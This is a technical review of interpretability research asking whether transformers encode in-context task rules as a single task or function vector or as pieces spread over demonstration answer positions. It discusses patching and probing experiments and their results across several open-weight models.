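# Distributed Representations of Task Rules in Transformers: Is In-Context Learning Abstract Task Encoding?

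## What does it mean for a transformer to represent a task rule?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model continues with "Yellow", although nothing in the text names the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use this example to ask how the model gets from the examples to the answer. The model may compress the examples into a single vector at one place and then use that vector to answer, or it may keep the rule in pieces at several places and use them together. A separate question is whether what the model stores depends on the particular words and layout of the examples or only on the rule behind them.

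To test any of this, researchers have to read and overwrite numbers inside a running model. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from models with public weights, of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, and from small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. (The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models.)

### An example prompt

A prompt from Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, will serve throughout: "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is". The rule is to answer 1 if the word has more than five letters and 0 otherwise, so the right continuation is 0. Each worked pair is a demonstration, and the new input at the end, "dog", is the query. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word here is one token, the prompt has ten positions:

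| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | cat | is | 0 | . | monkeys | is | 1 | . | dog | is |
| Role | input | "is" | answer | separator | input | "is" | answer | separator | query | "is" (final position) |

Positions 3 and 7 are the answer positions. Position 10 is the final position, where the model produces its prediction.

Two demonstrations do not determine the rule. Suppose the rule must have the form "1 if the word has more than k letters". Then "cat is 0" requires k to be at least 3, and "monkeys is 1" requires k to be at most 6, which leaves four candidates. All four give 0 for "dog", but they give different answers for "horse". Adding "horse is 0. rabbit is 1." would leave only k = 5. Rules of other forms also fit the original two demonstrations, such as "1 if the word is a plural". A correct answer for "dog" is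 therefore weak evidence that a model represents the length rule, and an informative test needs queries with lengths near the boundary.

Many popular test tasks are unlike this. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, tested LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on naming a country's capital. One demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 70%, and further ones added little. On the length rule, with strings of random characters in place of words, accuracy passed 80% only with more than seven demonstrations. One demonstration of the capital task is nearly enough to identify a relation the model learned in training, but the length rule requires the model to combine several demonstrations, because each one only narrows down the possible rules. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts comes from which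 kind of task researchers chose to study.

### Addresses inside the model

At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. In LLaMA-7B the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to what is already there instead of replacing it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at one position as

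h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + ... + a(ℓ,J)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and m(ℓ) is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on that position alone. The terms a(ℓ,1) to a(ℓ,J) are the outputs of the layer's J attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens each stream to an addressable memory that attention heads read from and write to.

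The comparison is useful because every activation (any number or vector that the model computes on the way to its output) has an address. In the residual stream, the address is a layer and a position, while the address of a single head's output also includes the head. For example, "layer 14, position 10" is the address of the residual stream state at the final "is" after fourteen layers.

In the models discussed here, information flows only forward through the text. The state at position 3 can reflect "cat is 0" but not the later demonstration about monkeys, whereas the state at position 7 can reflect both. A vector at a late answer position may therefore contain information about the rule from earlier demonstrations as well as its own.

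Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation", and in that sense the vector at such an address is trivially one. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three stricter criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. For example, a model that inferred a rule about plurals from the example prompt would answer 1 for "cats", and it would be natural to trace the error to a state that misrepresents the rule. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that criteria tied to a particular task make claims about representation less general. It also drops the criterion about error, on the ground that representation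 and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Experiments on in-context learning mostly try to show that activations carry information about the rule and that the model uses it.

### The two accounts as formulas

Let S stand for the demonstrations and x for the query. On the single-location account,

output = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

Hendel and colleagues describe A as a learning algorithm that turns the demonstrations into a vector θ, which they call the task vector, and f as the application of the rule to the query. They take this division from statistical learning theory, where a learner fits a parameter to its data and afterwards needs only the parameter. For the example prompt, θ could in principle hold just the cut-off and which side of it gets the 1. They place θ in the residual stream at the final position, after a number of layers that they determine by experiment.

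The formula requires that θ not depend on the query, so the same vector should work for "dog" and for "elephant". It also requires that f depend on the demonstrations only through θ. The architecture enforces neither condition, because attention gives the final position access to the query and all the demonstrations at every layer. A model could instead behave like a nearest-neighbour method, which never forms a rule. It would keep both demonstrations, match "dog" to "cat" rather than "monkeys" because their lengths are closer, and copy the 0.

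On the distributed account,

output = f(x; φ1, ..., φn)

where φj is a vector at the answer position of demonstration j. In the example, φ1 sits at the "0" and φ2 at the "1". Zheng and colleagues put the idea in words in 2024, when they wrote that all these vectors contribute to the output "in a distributed manner".

Written this way, the distributed formula includes the single-location formula as a special case. If the model first merges φ1 to φn into one vector without using the query, and then uses only that vector, the merged vector is θ. The two accounts disagree about whether such a bottleneck exists. On the single-location account, one vector at some layer holds everything the answer needs from the demonstrations. On the distributed account, no layer has such a vector, because the pieces either never merge or merge in a way that depends on the query. Both accounts could be right about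 different tasks. Zheng and colleagues argue roughly this in the 2026 version, where the pieces converge into one vector for tasks such as naming capitals and stay apart for tasks such as the length rule.

### Four meanings of "distributed"

The account above covers representations distributed over positions. In the literature, "distributed" can also mean spread over layers, heads or dimensions, and a finding about one kind of distribution does not carry over to the others.

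Distribution over positions means that the states at several tokens each hold part of what the model needs, as with the "0" and the "1" above. Distribution over layers means that no single layer holds all of it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusal, a model's tendency to decline a request, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A researcher may find one direction in the residual stream that switches refusal on and off, but the model may also encode refusal in other layers and components they have not found. Distribution over heads means that several attention heads contribute to the effect and none accounts for it alone.

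Distribution over dimensions is the oldest of the four meanings, and Barez and colleagues trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. A concept is distributed in this way if it corresponds to a pattern across many entries of one vector. In the residual stream this property is not very informative, because it depends largely on the choice of axes, and no operation there favours one set of axes over another. For example, in a stream with only two entries, a feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is carried by both entries, but after a suitable rotation of the axes the same direction becomes (1, 0) and one entry carries it all. The individual axes do have a meaning inside the feed-forward network, where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately.

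A representation can be distributed in one of these ways and local in another. To build function vectors in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers of 16 heads, Todd and colleagues pick the 10 heads out of 448 with the largest causal effect across a range of tasks. For a given task, they average each head's output at the final position and add the ten averages. The resulting vector draws on several heads in several layers, but only one position. Zheng and colleagues instead copy the states at all the answer positions within a single layer, so their representation is distributed over positions but local in depth. A paper that reports a "distributed" task representation may therefore be compatible with the single-location account, if "distributed" refers to heads or dimensions.

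### What "abstract" means

An encoding is abstract, in the sense that matters here, if it stays the same when the surface of the prompt changes and the rule does not. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, state this as an invariance. With E for the encoding, p for a prompt, and T for the set of changes that preserve the concept,

E(t(p)) = E(p) for every t in T

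Everything depends on what T contains, and a claim of abstraction means little until its author has said. For the example prompt there are at least four candidates:

- **Words:** "pen is 0. lanterns is 1. cup is" has the same rule and none of the same nouns.
- **Labels:** "no" and "yes" could replace 0 and 1.
- **Format:** an arrow could replace "is", or the prompt could become a multiple-choice question.
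- **Language:** "chat est 0. singes est 1. chien est" still follows the rule, since the French words have four, six and five letters.

Whether the labels are part of a task rule depends on how the rule is stated. Changing the labels changes the rule "long words get a 1", but not the rule "sort words by whether they exceed five letters". An encoding could keep the sorting criterion separate from the names of the two classes, but that is a stronger property than being unaffected by the choice of nouns.

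The encoding must also differ between rules, because a vector that was the same for every prompt would satisfy the equation. Real activations never match exactly, so researchers measure invariance by degree. They usually test whether two prompts with the same rule in different formats have more similar vectors than two prompts with different rules in the same format.

Some papers use "abstract" more loosely. When Zheng and colleagues describe their answer-position vectors as a high-level abstraction, they mean that the vectors in the middle layers still work after the researchers remove information about each string's length. This is evidence that the vectors are more than a record of the input, but it does not show whether they would still work in a different format or language.

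Whether an encoding is abstract and whether it is distributed over positions are independent questions. All four combinations are coherent:

| | Abstract | Tied to the surface |
|---|---|---|
| **One position** | The final "is" holds one vector for the length rule, and the vector is the same for French words or a multiple-choice layout. | The final "is" holds one vector for the whole task, but a change of layout produces a different vector. |
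| **Several positions** | Each answer position holds its share of the rule, such as "short words get 0", in a form that any short word would produce. | Each answer position holds a record of its own pair, such as "cat goes with 0", and the model compares the query with these records. |

Showing that a single vector can trigger a task does not establish whether the vector encodes an abstract rule or the rule together with the layout of the prompt it came from.

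Causal importance does not imply abstraction either. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson presented the same relations, such as "hot → cold" for antonyms, as open questions in English, as open questions in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. The attention heads that most influenced the answer were largely different from those whose outputs stayed stable across the three formats. So a model can encode a rule abstractly and still rely mainly on something else to answer.

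### Probing and patching

Probing tests whether a model's internal state carries information about the task rule. To test the state at layer 14, position 10, a researcher writes many prompts that follow the length rule and many that follow another rule, such as "1 if the word begins with a vowel", using the same stock of words for both. The researcher runs the model on every prompt, records the vector at that layer and position, and labels it with the prompt's rule. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. The probe is usually linear, which means that it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts. If the two rules are equally common, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a score well above that means that the vector carries information about the rule that a linear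 probe can read.

Part of the probe's accuracy may come from its own flexibility, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, is more informative than the first probe's accuracy alone.

Even perfect probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that a probe at one position identified the task with 100% accuracy, but copying the state at that position into another prompt transferred the task in 0% of cases.

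Copying of this kind is called activation patching, and it is the standard test of whether a model uses a representation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in the property of interest, runs the model on one of them (the donor), and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt (the recipient) and replaces the activation at a chosen address with the saved one. The rest of the computation proceeds as normal, so any change in the output is an effect of the patch. Repeating this at many addresses maps where the property matters.

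For the example, the recipient could have its labels reversed: "cat is 1. monkeys is 0. dog is". Without a patch, a model that follows the demonstrations should answer 1. If a patch from the original prompt changes the answer to 0, it may have carried over the rule, or only the donor's own answer, which was also 0. Using a different query in the donor separates these possibilities. With "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. elephant is", the donor's answer is 1, so a patch that moves only the answer leaves the recipient at 1, while a patch that moves the rule changes it to 0. Hendel and colleagues extract θ with a dummy query for a related reason, so that the vector doesn't depend on the query they test it on.

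The size of the effect of patching a set of components C is

s(C) = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is a measure of performance, such as the model's score for the right label minus its score for the wrong one.

Patching can run in two directions. Copying from an intact prompt into a corrupted one, such as one with random labels, tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted prompt into the intact one tests whether the site is necessary, since the behaviour should fail if the model depended on what was there. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other and use two toy circuits to explain why.

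Suppose the rule is split between two answer positions, 3 and 7, and the model needs both, like an AND gate. Damaging either position breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't recover it because the other is still corrupt, so a researcher has to restore both together. Now suppose each position holds the complete rule and the model can use either, like an OR gate. Restoring one is then enough, and damaging one does no harm. A researcher who only restores or only damages single positions can therefore miss one that matters. In practice, the results are also a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues note that the set of components a researcher identifies typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

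If copying the final position's state from layer 14 of an intact run restores the task, the rule has reached that position by that layer. But the state also depends on intact computation in every earlier layer, and those layers may have held the rule in pieces at the answer positions.

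## What is the evidence that a single vector carries the task?

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues copied one internal state from a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt without any, and the model performed the task. Todd and colleagues independently got a similar result that year with a vector they built from the outputs of a few attention heads. The evidence for the single-location account comes mainly from these two experiments and later attempts to repeat them.

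### Task vectors

Given only the prompt "France ->", the model Llama 2 continues with "Italy". The forum post *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* changes that answer by replacing one of the model's internal states. It first runs the model on "Egypt -> Cairo, Norway -> Oslo, Estonia ->" and saves the state at the last arrow in layer 14. It then runs the model on "France ->" and overwrites the arrow's state in the same layer with the saved one. The model now answers "Paris". The saved state must hold more than an answer, because the right answer to the prompt it came from is "Tallinn".

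Hendel and colleagues use the same procedure with more controls. They run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum" in a task that maps fruits to colours, and take the state at the final arrow after L layers as the task vector θ. They then run the model on the real query and an arrow, with no demonstrations, and replace the arrow's state at layer L with θ. Using a dummy query keeps θ independent of the real query. Because the second run never contains the demonstrations, the later layers can get information about them only through θ. The procedure therefore enforces both conditions of the single-location formula. They also tried to make θ independent of the query by blocking attention to the query, but that worked poorly.

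They tested 18 tasks on seven models: LLaMA at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J at 6 billion, and Pythia at 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. The tasks covered letters and lists, translation, word forms and antonyms, and facts such as capitals. Every answer was a single token. They chose L by trying each layer on separate development examples, and a middle layer worked best in every model. Averaged over tasks, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. With the query alone, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

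The averages hide large differences between tasks. In LLaMA-7B, the vector raised accuracy at naming the last item of a list from 3% to 100%, and it did slightly better than demonstrations on "give the next letter" (94% against 88%). It reached 60% on converting a letter to uppercase, compared with 100% for demonstrations. In the smallest Pythia model, English-to-Spanish translation reached 26% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations. Some of the successes are also uninformative. LLaMA-30B named the first item of a list correctly 96% of the time with neither demonstrations nor a vector, so the vector could raise accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points.

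In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of a different task with the same kind of input. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the vector for "uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. Its output matched the "first item" vector rather than the "last item" demonstrations in 78% of cases, and the "-ing form" vector rather than the past-tense demonstrations in 95%. The output mostly followed the vector even though the later layers could still attend to the demonstrations.

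This is the best evidence in either paper that the model uses the vector in preference to the demonstrations, but it covers only three pairs of tasks, and the patch may itself disrupt the model's use of the demonstrations. An attention head uses the state at its own position to compute where to attend, so replacing that state also changes what later heads retrieve from the demonstrations. In an ordinary run, the state at the final arrow might direct later heads back to particular demonstrations, and a patch from another task would remove that behaviour.

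The team also made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA-7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. To see what a vector contains, they passed it directly through the model's output layer and listed the words that scored highest. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA-13B, the list included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. The other models' lists were less striking. For the "-ing form" task, GPT-J's vector gave words such as "getting" and "storing", which are typical answers rather than descriptions of the task, and Pythia-12B's gave mostly common short words and single letters.

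Readable words like these may be a by-product. In the forum post, "reverse" was among the top words at the final position while Llama 2 was reversing sequences of numbers, but subtracting that word's direction from the state did not change the model's output.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues first built something close to a task vector by averaging GPT-J's final-position state over many antonym prompts. When they added this vector at layer 12 to a prompt that contained only a query, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the final position.

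Their method is causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given component. For a task t, they took 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. For head j in layer ℓ they averaged the head's output at the final position:

ā(ℓ,j) = mean of a(ℓ,j) over the prompts for task t

Next they shuffled the labels. The demonstrations "hot → cold, big → small, fast → slow" might become "hot → slow, big → cold, fast → small". The words and the layout stay the same, but the pairs no longer share a relation, and the model gives the right answer less often. They ran the model on such a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average ā(ℓ,j) from the intact prompts, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

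CIE(ℓ,j) = P(y | shuffled prompt, head (ℓ,j) set to ā(ℓ,j)) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

The heads were ranked by their causal indirect effect (CIE), averaged over 25 shuffled prompts per task and, in GPT-J, over 18 tasks. The top head in GPT-J scored about 0.053, which means that restoring it alone raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average, so no single head comes close to carrying the task.

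The function vector is the sum of the averages over the set A of top-ranked heads:

v(t) = sum of ā(ℓ,j) over the heads (ℓ,j) in A

The set A is the same for every task, and only the averages differ. It has 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and 100 in Llama 2 70B, which is 2 to 3% of each model's heads. To test the vector, the team added it to the state at the final position about a third of the way through the layers, whereas Hendel and colleagues' patch overwrites the state.

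The main results are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. Todd and colleagues scored only queries the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so a score of 100% would mean the vector fully replaces the demonstrations.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + vector | Query alone | Query alone + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
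| GPT-J | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

On 34 further tasks, the vector brought accuracy on the query alone to 46% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2 70B.

The function vector works much better after shuffled demonstrations than after none. Shuffled demonstrations still show the layout and the kind of word that should come next, and the vector probably supplies these less reliably than the relation. If so, the function vector doesn't carry everything that demonstrations normally contribute.

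Todd and colleagues also added the vectors to ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it. Across five such sentences, accuracy was 46 to 68% with the antonym vector, 19 to 51% with the English-to-French vector, and 16 to 67% with the past-tense vector. The scoring was generous, since the right word could appear anywhere in the first five generated tokens. The researchers also kept adding the vector at each new token. The French vector sometimes switched the rest of the sentence into French, which went beyond the demonstrations.

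These vectors rely on later layers to compute the answer from the query, rather than containing the answer or working by simple arithmetic on word meanings. If adding a fixed vector v to the representation of any word gave its antonym, then big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0 and v would do nothing. Yet one function vector produces antonyms in both directions, so simple addition cannot explain its effect. A vector that shifted the output directly should also work at any layer, but function vectors lose nearly all their effect when researchers add them in roughly the last third of the network.

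Promoting a class of words, such as capital cities, from which the model picks a suitable one explains part of the vector's effect, but not all of it. To test this, the team built substitute vectors that favour the same output words as the original. For antonyms, a substitute that matched the top 100 words reached 5% accuracy and one that matched the entire vocabulary reached 40%, against 48% for the original. For capitals, the top-100 substitute reached 58% and the full-vocabulary one 29%, against 83% for the original.

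### Adding vectors together

If function vectors encode tasks in a systematic way, sums of them might encode combined tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks: copy the first item, copy the last item, and give the capital of the first item. They then computed

v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

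The subtraction should remove "first" and "copy" and leave "last" and "capital", so that the model answers "Paris". In GPT-J, the combined vector gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task and 32% for prompting with ten demonstrations. The combined vector was right 37% of the time in Llama 2 13B and 94% in Llama 2 70B. Other combinations failed. When the task was to translate the last item into French, GPT-J was right 45% of the time with demonstrations and 6% with the combined vector.

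The authors suggest that selecting an item and transforming it may be separate mechanisms, which separate parts of the vector can trigger. The successes support this for some pairs of operations, but they do not show that tasks in general break down into parts that can be added together. Results also vary between models of the same family, which makes a general rule unlikely.

### What "single" means

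A task vector is a single vector in the sense that it is the state at one position in one layer of one run. That state contains everything the model has written at that position so far, including information about the dummy query, so it represents more than the task.

To make a single function vector, researchers add up the outputs of several heads at one position. They then inject the total at one layer, whereas in an ordinary run those outputs enter the residual stream at different layers, with other computation in between. Researchers also usually average the vector over 100 prompts, which removes whatever was peculiar to any one set of demonstrations. The exact vector may therefore not appear in any individual run. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) skips the averaging and sums the heads' outputs on a single prompt, which gives a separate function vector for each set of demonstrations.

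Todd and colleagues tested whether the summing matters by instead adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. In GPT-J, this worked about as well as adding the single sum.

### How much depends on the choice of heads

Shuffling labels and restoring heads one at a time is only one way to choose which heads to sum. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared it with a method that needs no shuffled prompts. They first estimate what each head would be expected to write at a given token, such as the colon in "hot: cold", from its average behaviour on ordinary text. They call this the head's mean field. For each head they compute

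r(ℓ,j) = average output on the task's prompts − expected output from ordinary text

and select the ten heads for which r is longest. They can then inject either the heads' average outputs, as Todd and colleagues do, or the deviations r.

In Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model with 208 heads, the two methods agreed on only two or three heads out of ten. The causal method picked heads in layers 12 to 15, and the deviation method mostly picked heads in layers 6 to 9. The table gives accuracy when the prompt contains only the query and the summed vector is injected.

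| Task | Causal heads, average outputs | Causal heads, deviations | Deviation heads, average outputs | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

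The first column of figures gives the results for the standard recipe. A researcher who used only that recipe would conclude that Gemma has no function vector for French translation, and one who used only the deviation heads would conclude that it has none for capitals. A vector's failure to transfer a task is therefore weak evidence that the model has no function vector for that task, because the vector may have been built from the wrong heads.

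On GPT-J, which Todd and colleagues used for much of their work, the choice mattered much less. The deviation method recovered between four and seven of their ten heads, depending on the task, and the two sets performed equally well on all three tasks that Adler and colleagues tried. Ten random heads transferred the task at most 1% of the time, so adding the outputs of arbitrary heads does not produce the effect. On the past-tense task, the sets shared only four heads, yet both reached at least 97%. The comparison does not show whether several sets of heads carry much the same information or the four shared heads produce most of the effect.

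Adler and colleagues also repeated the test of summing the heads' vectors, and in Gemma summing did lower accuracy. Injecting each head's vector at its own layer gave 57% accuracy on average, against 44% for one summed vector, and raised the best result for French translation from 38% to 71%. Combining the heads into one vector at one layer evidently loses some of what they contribute.

### Other models and other tasks

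Later attempts to repeat the 2023 results on more models have had mixed success. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of vector on word-pair tasks from the original papers, using up to 36 models from 14 families with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Results varied widely, even after trying injection at every layer. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used four newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Task vectors reached 87 to 95% on conversion to uppercase, compared with 100% for demonstrations, and 30 to 53% on translation, compared with 66 to 71% for demonstrations. Function vectors for translation reached 64% in one Llama model and 0% in the smaller Qwen model. The 0% is hard to interpret, given how much the choice of heads matters in Gemma.

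Some of the variation is related to what the model can already do. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measured function vectors on 12 tasks in six models and found that they worked best where the model already did well given only the query, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. When the task was to name a thing's category, the vector reached 9% accuracy in a Llama model and 90% in a Gemma model. The paper concludes that function vectors redirect existing abilities and do not teach new ones. Most of the tasks in the two 2023 papers use relations that the model learned in training, so the vector only has to indicate which relation to use. A single vector would have to do more for a rule like the word-length one, and neither 2023 paper reports testing such a rule.

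In a weaker model, the vector may indicate even less. Adler and colleagues injected their deviation vector for capitals into GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. The model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but only one answer was correct. The vector set the category of the answer without connecting it to the query.

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that more complex ones may need more than one vector. When Xiong and colleagues tested list reversal, for instance, task vectors never exceeded 10% accuracy, while demonstrations gave 22 to 67%.

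### Does the model rely on the vector?

For many simple tasks, the experiments show that inserting one vector at the final position is enough, or nearly enough, to make a capable model perform the task without demonstrations. They provide much less evidence about whether the model needs that vector when demonstrations are present, because neither paper removes it from an ordinary run to see whether the model still performs the task. A model that can get the answer either from a compressed vector or by attending directly to the demonstrations could pass nearly every test described above.

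The conflict experiment is the exception, but it has the weakness already mentioned. Studies that disable function-vector heads address the question more directly. Xiong and colleagues cite one by Yin and Steinhardt in which learning from a few demonstrations depended mainly on these heads and not on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. However, the two groups overlap. Three of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues chose in GPT-J also behave as induction heads on repeated random text. They also describe function vectors as "not yet a complete accounting" of in-context learning.

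Their paper also shows that the ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answer positions of the demonstrations when they write to the final position. The heads may therefore build the vector from pieces of the rule that the model stored at those answer positions.

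## What is the evidence that the rule is spread over the examples?

An earlier paper, *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), helps to explain why GPT-J's function-vector heads attend mostly to the answer positions. It found that the state at a demonstration's answer word collects information from the text before it, and that the model later uses these states to answer the query. Zheng and colleagues built on this finding and argue that for some rules the model never merges the answer-position states into one task vector, so the rule stays spread over the examples.

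### How answer words collect information

Wang and colleagues studied text classification in GPT-J and in GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. A typical prompt contained a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", a second review followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then the review to classify. Their other datasets covered question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue.

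To find out which links between positions matter, they computed a saliency score for each link in each layer:

I(ℓ) = | sum over heads h of A(h,ℓ) × ∂L/∂A(h,ℓ) |

Here A(h,ℓ) is the attention weight that head h gives to one position when it updates another, and L is the loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer more probability. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so multiplying the weight by the derivative estimates the effect of removing the link between the two positions. If the weight is 0.2 and the derivative is −1.5, the product is −0.3, and removing the link should raise the loss by about 0.3. This is only a linear estimate, and heads with opposite effects cancel in the sum.

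The links from a demonstration's text to its answer word scored highly in the early layers, and the links from the answer words to the final position dominated in the later layers. A test of the early-layer pattern blocked the answer words from attending to any earlier text. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the model's output substantially, but blocking it in the last five layers, or for randomly chosen other words, made little difference.

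They also replaced the demonstrations with only the saved states of the answer words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J's average accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 56.8% for the full demonstrations. With random words in place of the answer words it fell to 31.5%, although the best of 20 random selections reached 52.3%. The answer words' states were not enough by themselves. Without the formatting words, the model gave common words such as "the" a higher probability than any of the labels, which suggests that it had lost information about what kind of answer to give.

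Other positions hold task information too. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) restricted which parts of the demonstrations the query could attend to, always leaving the answer words visible. Llama 2 7B averaged 38% on six classification datasets when the query could also attend to the content words. With the template words, such as "Answer:", visible instead, it averaged 67%, close to the 71% it reached with everything visible. In "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is", the template words are "is" and the full stops, so the 0 and the 1 may not hold everything the model uses.

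*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes more exactly what an answer word's state contains in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The state works like an entry in a lookup table. Later attention heads find it by the class of the sentence before the label, then retrieve the label from it. The state is therefore closer to a record of one classified example than to a share of a general rule.

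### Knowledge tasks and categorisation tasks

Zheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task. In a knowledge task, such as naming a country's capital, the model has probably learned the pairs in training. In a categorisation task, only the demonstrations determine which inputs get a 0 and which get a 1. They used four categorisation tasks. In two of them, a string gets a 1 if it is longer than five characters; one uses simple strings such as "abaabb" and the other uses mixed strings such as "aFeXGb". In the third, a digit gets a 1 if it is 5 or more. In the last, called 2-D, a pair of numbers gets a 1 if the second is at least as large as the first, so (0,1) gets a 1 and (7,4) gets a 0.

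The capitals and string length tasks were examined most closely, mainly in LLaMA-7B. At layer 14, the saliency scores for both tasks were highest on the links from the answer positions to the final "is". For capitals, the scores rose towards the later demonstrations, which suggests that the later answer positions had gathered information from the earlier ones. The scores for string length showed no such trend.

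The two tasks also differed when the researchers erased the states at answer positions by setting them to zero or to random values. Accuracy on capitals did not drop much until they had erased every answer position, while accuracy on string length fell gradually as they erased more. They concluded that in the string-length task, the information is spread across the answer positions.

However, the single-location account can explain the same result. Erasing three of the eight answer positions leaves the model with roughly five usable demonstrations. The model gets most of what it needs for capitals from one demonstration, but it needs several to infer the string rule. Accuracy on strings should therefore fall gradually even if the model later compresses the surviving demonstrations into one vector. The erasures show that the model needs several demonstrations and uses their answer positions,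 but not whether it ever combines their information in one place.

### Copying local and global vectors

Patching tests the disagreement more directly. A local task vector is the state at one demonstration's answer position, and the paper calls the state at the final "is" the global task vector. The local patch copies the states at all the answer positions in a normal prompt into a second prompt, which has the same number of demonstrations but different inputs and random labels. The global patch copies the state at the final "is" into a prompt that contains only a query.

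Local vectors worked best when patched in layers 6 to 10, and global vectors in layers 12 to 15. Both kinds worked on capitals. On string length, the local vectors restored part of the model's accuracy, while the global vector left it near the 50% expected from guessing. Patching in more of the local vectors also improved the results.

The global vector's failure on categorisation is better evidence for the distributed account than the order of the layers. The order fits the idea that information first collects at the answer positions and then moves to the final position, but the single-location account predicts the same order, because the model has to read the demonstrations before it can compress them.

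The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B, using the best layer for each kind of patch. "Single" means the patched states came from one prompt, and "averaged" means the researchers averaged the states at each position over many prompts. For the last column, they averaged the local vectors of one prompt over its answer positions.

| Task | Demonstrations, no patch | Global, single | Global, averaged | Local, single | Local, averaged | Local, averaged over positions |
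|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple strings | 79% | 49% | 63% | 66% | 58% | 66% |
| Mixed strings | 80% | 55% | 56% | 65% | 61% | 39% |
| Digits | 69% | 63% | 57% | 65% | 68% | 60% |
| 2-D, 8 demonstrations | 59% | 53% | 49% | 59% | 52% | 38% |
| 2-D, 16 demonstrations | 67% | 53% | 49% | 55% | 52% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 86% | 75% | 79% | 81% | 80% | 0% |
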